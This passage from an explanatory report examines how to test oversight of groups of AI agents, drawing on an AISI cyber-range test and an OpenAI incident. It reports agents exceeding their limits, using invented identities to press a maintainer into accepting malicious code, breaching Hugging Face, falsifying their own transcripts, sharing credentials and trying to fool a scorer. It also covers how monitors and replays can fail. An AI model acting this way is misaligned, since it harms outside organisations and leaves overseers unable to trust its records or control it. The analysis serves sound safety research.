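However large a single group grows, its effective sample size is again limited to 1/ρ. In the July attack, 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part. If they had decided independently, the margin of error on that share would be about 3 percentage points either way. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample would be only two, and the 58 per cent figure would be almost useless for predicting what share of the next group would join. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because estimating ρ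 requires seeing how much groups differ, which is impossible with one group.

For many purposes, the relevant outcome is whether the group as a whole caused an unauthorised result. Each group then counts as one observation, however many agents it has.

A run of good results can also be misleading. If 60 independent groups produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent, because at that rate there is a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95^60) that 60 groups would all pass. A company running 200 such groups a month would then expect ten failures a month. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 groups without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 per cent would take nearly 3,000.

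Comparing two oversight mechanisms also requires testing many groups of agents. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a reviewer cuts the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent, testers need about 200 groups with the reviewer and 200 without.

All of this assumes that the groups are independent. Testers have to give each group its own storage and credentials and wipe them afterwards, or one group may use what another discovered, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Even perfectly isolated groups share a model and perhaps a task. Running sixty groups on the same task shows only how the model behaves on that task, so it is usually better to spread them over many tasks.

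### A live test that went wrong

AISI's July test was meant to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI ran 122 trials with seven models, gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It later found 19 actions in ten of the trials that went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one trial.

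In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

Most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, but the runs were not entirely separate. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. The attempt on the open-source project was mainly one agent's work, so it would probably fail the contribution test for a risk taken by a group, though the sharing of accounts comes closer to passing.

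Because of this contact between runs, the ten failures can't be counted as independent. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine. Nine runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent, so the result gives little reason to call those models safe.

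The AISI incident tested several safeguards, although AISI had not planned it as a test of oversight and had no comparison runs with a different kind of supervision. The maintainer's review, a cross-check by a person outside the group, worked. A member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving its systems, but AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

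One good decision by a maintainer is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would decide the same way. A test would need to send many proposals, some sound and some malicious, to reviewers who had agreed to take part but did not know which ones were malicious.

### What a replay can and cannot show

A replay tests a new monitoring system on the record of an old incident to see when the system would have raised the alarm. It takes few resources, puts nobody at risk, and uses behaviour that occurred in practice. Based on a replay, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

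The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI doesn't give the method or the exact time of the alert. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on 11 July. If OpenAI counts from then, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had taken over the machine rented from Modal at 08:30 on 9 July, so an alert could fit OpenAI's description and still be too late for Modal's customer. The alert may well have come earlier, since OpenAI also says the monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity.

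Replaying one attack also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert on every run would have caught this attack too. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same system, with the same settings, on a large sample of ordinary work and publish how often it raised an alert.

Hindsight also makes the result look better. OpenAI says that lessons from the incident helped it find similar behaviour in past runs. If engineers adjusted the monitor after reading the July transcripts, its success on those transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch something new. A better trial would freeze the monitor, then run it on incidents its designers had not seen, perhaps from another company.

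The record also covers only what agents did when nobody stopped them, so it is not a guide to how they would have responded to an intervention. If OpenAI had blocked the message board on 9 July, some agents might have given up and others might have looked for another channel, but the July transcripts cannot show how many would have done each.

In another preliminary replay, OpenAI tested auto-review, a system in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they take effect. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If "most" meant 90 per cent, and each action had an independent chance of getting through, an agent that tried ten dangerous actions would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. But blocking an early action could have prevented many later ones, so the system might be more effective than the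 replay suggests.

One way to address this problem is to restart agents from a saved point in the old run, turn on the new safeguard and let them continue. That requires the original model, but OpenAI has deactivated and locked away the research model that most of the attackers ran on. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment under better supervision.

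A replay also does not test the staff, who let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The company could test them with a drill, staging a harmless imitation of a known warning sign without telling the people on call, then recording whether they recognise it, whom they contact and how long the agents keep running. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check its technical controls, and it could test its staff regularly too.

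### Investigating after the event

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the most detailed outside study of a large group of agents, and it shows how hard such a study is. They visited OpenAI three times and interviewed nine researchers there. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments).

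For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI repeated the exercise on roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which meant the investigators had been studying a minority of the activity.

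OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. One miss in 100 is compatible with a gap of up to about 5 per cent, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. Using one record to find gaps in another is a good method for any investigation.

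The investigators changed their conclusions after a third visit, when they discovered that some agents had succeeded in altering records of their own actions. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers. The reading agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reading agent analysing the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reading agent, asked to look again, suggested that the case might be less worrying because other agents on the board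 had approved the submission.

This kind of mistake is to be expected when a reviewer resembles the author. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysing agents had lied, but are not confident they would have noticed. A partial remedy would be to give the same transcripts to a model from another developer and have people read every case where the two disagreed.

Counts also depended on how the investigators framed the question. One search found that at least 20 per cent of agents wanted to tamper with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 per cent. A search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, four to seven of which were false alarms. Exact percentages from such searches are less reliable than the finding that a behaviour occurred.

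OpenAI chose the study's dates, allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and agreed to seven questions. Those questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's response was adequate. The study is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but poor evidence about any oversight mechanism.

The investigators wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Anyone who depends on a company's goodwill for access will face the same pressure. AISI also intends to have METR review its own incident, and was still settling the scope of that review when it published its report. Reviewers would be in a stronger position if they agreed on access, scope and the right to publish before an incident.

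### Whether the records can be trusted

A test of oversight is reliable only if it accurately records what the agents did. The July agents that falsified their transcripts could appear to run one command while their machines ran another, although their preparations remained visible.

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in 7 per cent of transcripts. This figure is a minimum, because their search missed PHASEONE10841, which had also altered its record, and an earlier search for deception had not detected the practice at all. It also counts transcripts with at least one false entry, so the share of all entries that are false is likely to be far smaller.

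It is still unclear whether the tampering also affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts that contained false entries, and they think a scorer checking for cheating would probably have used similar transcripts. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors use and publishing the result.

If a monitor relied on records the agents had altered, agents that became better at tampering would appear to behave better. Testers can guard against this by measuring outcomes in records the agents don't control, such as the logs of the server under attack or of a payment system. They can check whether each event in those records also appears in the agents' transcripts.

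The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because agents could in principle have edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had regained administrator control of Artifactory a day earlier. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy is materially wrong. Part of an agent's transcript was also lost whenever its virtual machine was reset. The investigators estimate that the missing parts cover 3 to 4 per cent of what agents did after finding the board.

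The investigators even had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. They estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was around nine hours. The estimates are good enough for most of the account, but a reliable timestamp on every action would be much better for judging whether an alert came before a particular theft.

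### When agents suspect a test

Agents may behave differently if they think someone is testing them, which could make them look safer or more dangerous than they would be in ordinary work. An agent that expects a grader to punish rule-breaking may be unusually careful. An agent that thinks it is in a game may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise.

AISI can't yet say which applied to its agents. Its evidence on whether they knew they were acting on the real world is mixed. The technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agents believed them to be. AISI also reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but this is reassuring only to the extent that someone has searched ordinary use as thoroughly as AISI searched its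 122 runs.

The July agents plainly knew they were in a test, since they spent days trying to fool its scorer. They also knew that Hugging Face was outside it. Knowing about the test made them cautious towards the scorer but not towards outsiders. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated checks but very little about hiding from people. A test with an obvious scorer may therefore measure how agents behave towards scorers, which is a poor guide to how they behave towards a manager.

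Researchers could test whether agents behave differently when they believe a system is simulated. They would give all the agents the same task, but tell some that the systems were real, some that they were simulated, and the rest nothing. If the breach rate varied greatly between these versions, the test's overall rate would not be a reliable estimate for normal use. Little variation would be less conclusive, because the agents might not have believed what they were told. Comparing the test results with a carefully monitored sample of real work would help resolve that doubt.

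### From small groups to large ones

Testing 120 groups of ten agents gives far more independent results than testing one group of 1,200, but small groups may never show what a large one can do. If agents join an attack only after 20 others have, a group of ten will look safe however often testers run it. The recruiters and coordinators of the July board appeared in a group with hundreds of members, some of which ran for days. Such roles would have little chance to develop in a small, short trial. A thousand agents may also overwhelm human reviewers who can cope with ten.

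Some risks scale predictably with group size. If 2 per cent of groups of five fail, and agents fail independently, then groups of 320, each equivalent to 64 groups of five, should fail about 73 per cent of the time (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 64). Testers can make this prediction before they run the larger groups. A much higher failure rate would suggest that agents make one another more likely to fail. A much lower rate could mean that failures share a cause and so cluster in a few groups, or that agents restrain one another.

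Such a study needs many more small groups than large ones. If 2 per cent of groups of five fail, 20 such groups would probably produce no failures, while 500 would produce about ten. Testing those 500 groups and 20 groups of 320 would take 8,900 agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its July test, so a large developer could afford this, but most companies that use agents could not. They will have to rely on tests by developers or public bodies, which may use tasks unlike their own.

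A single company can also test only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, and open environments such as the public internet, which have no central authority. In the first kind, the company can run every agent in a trial. In the other two, it can only imitate other parties' agents, which their owners may change after the test.
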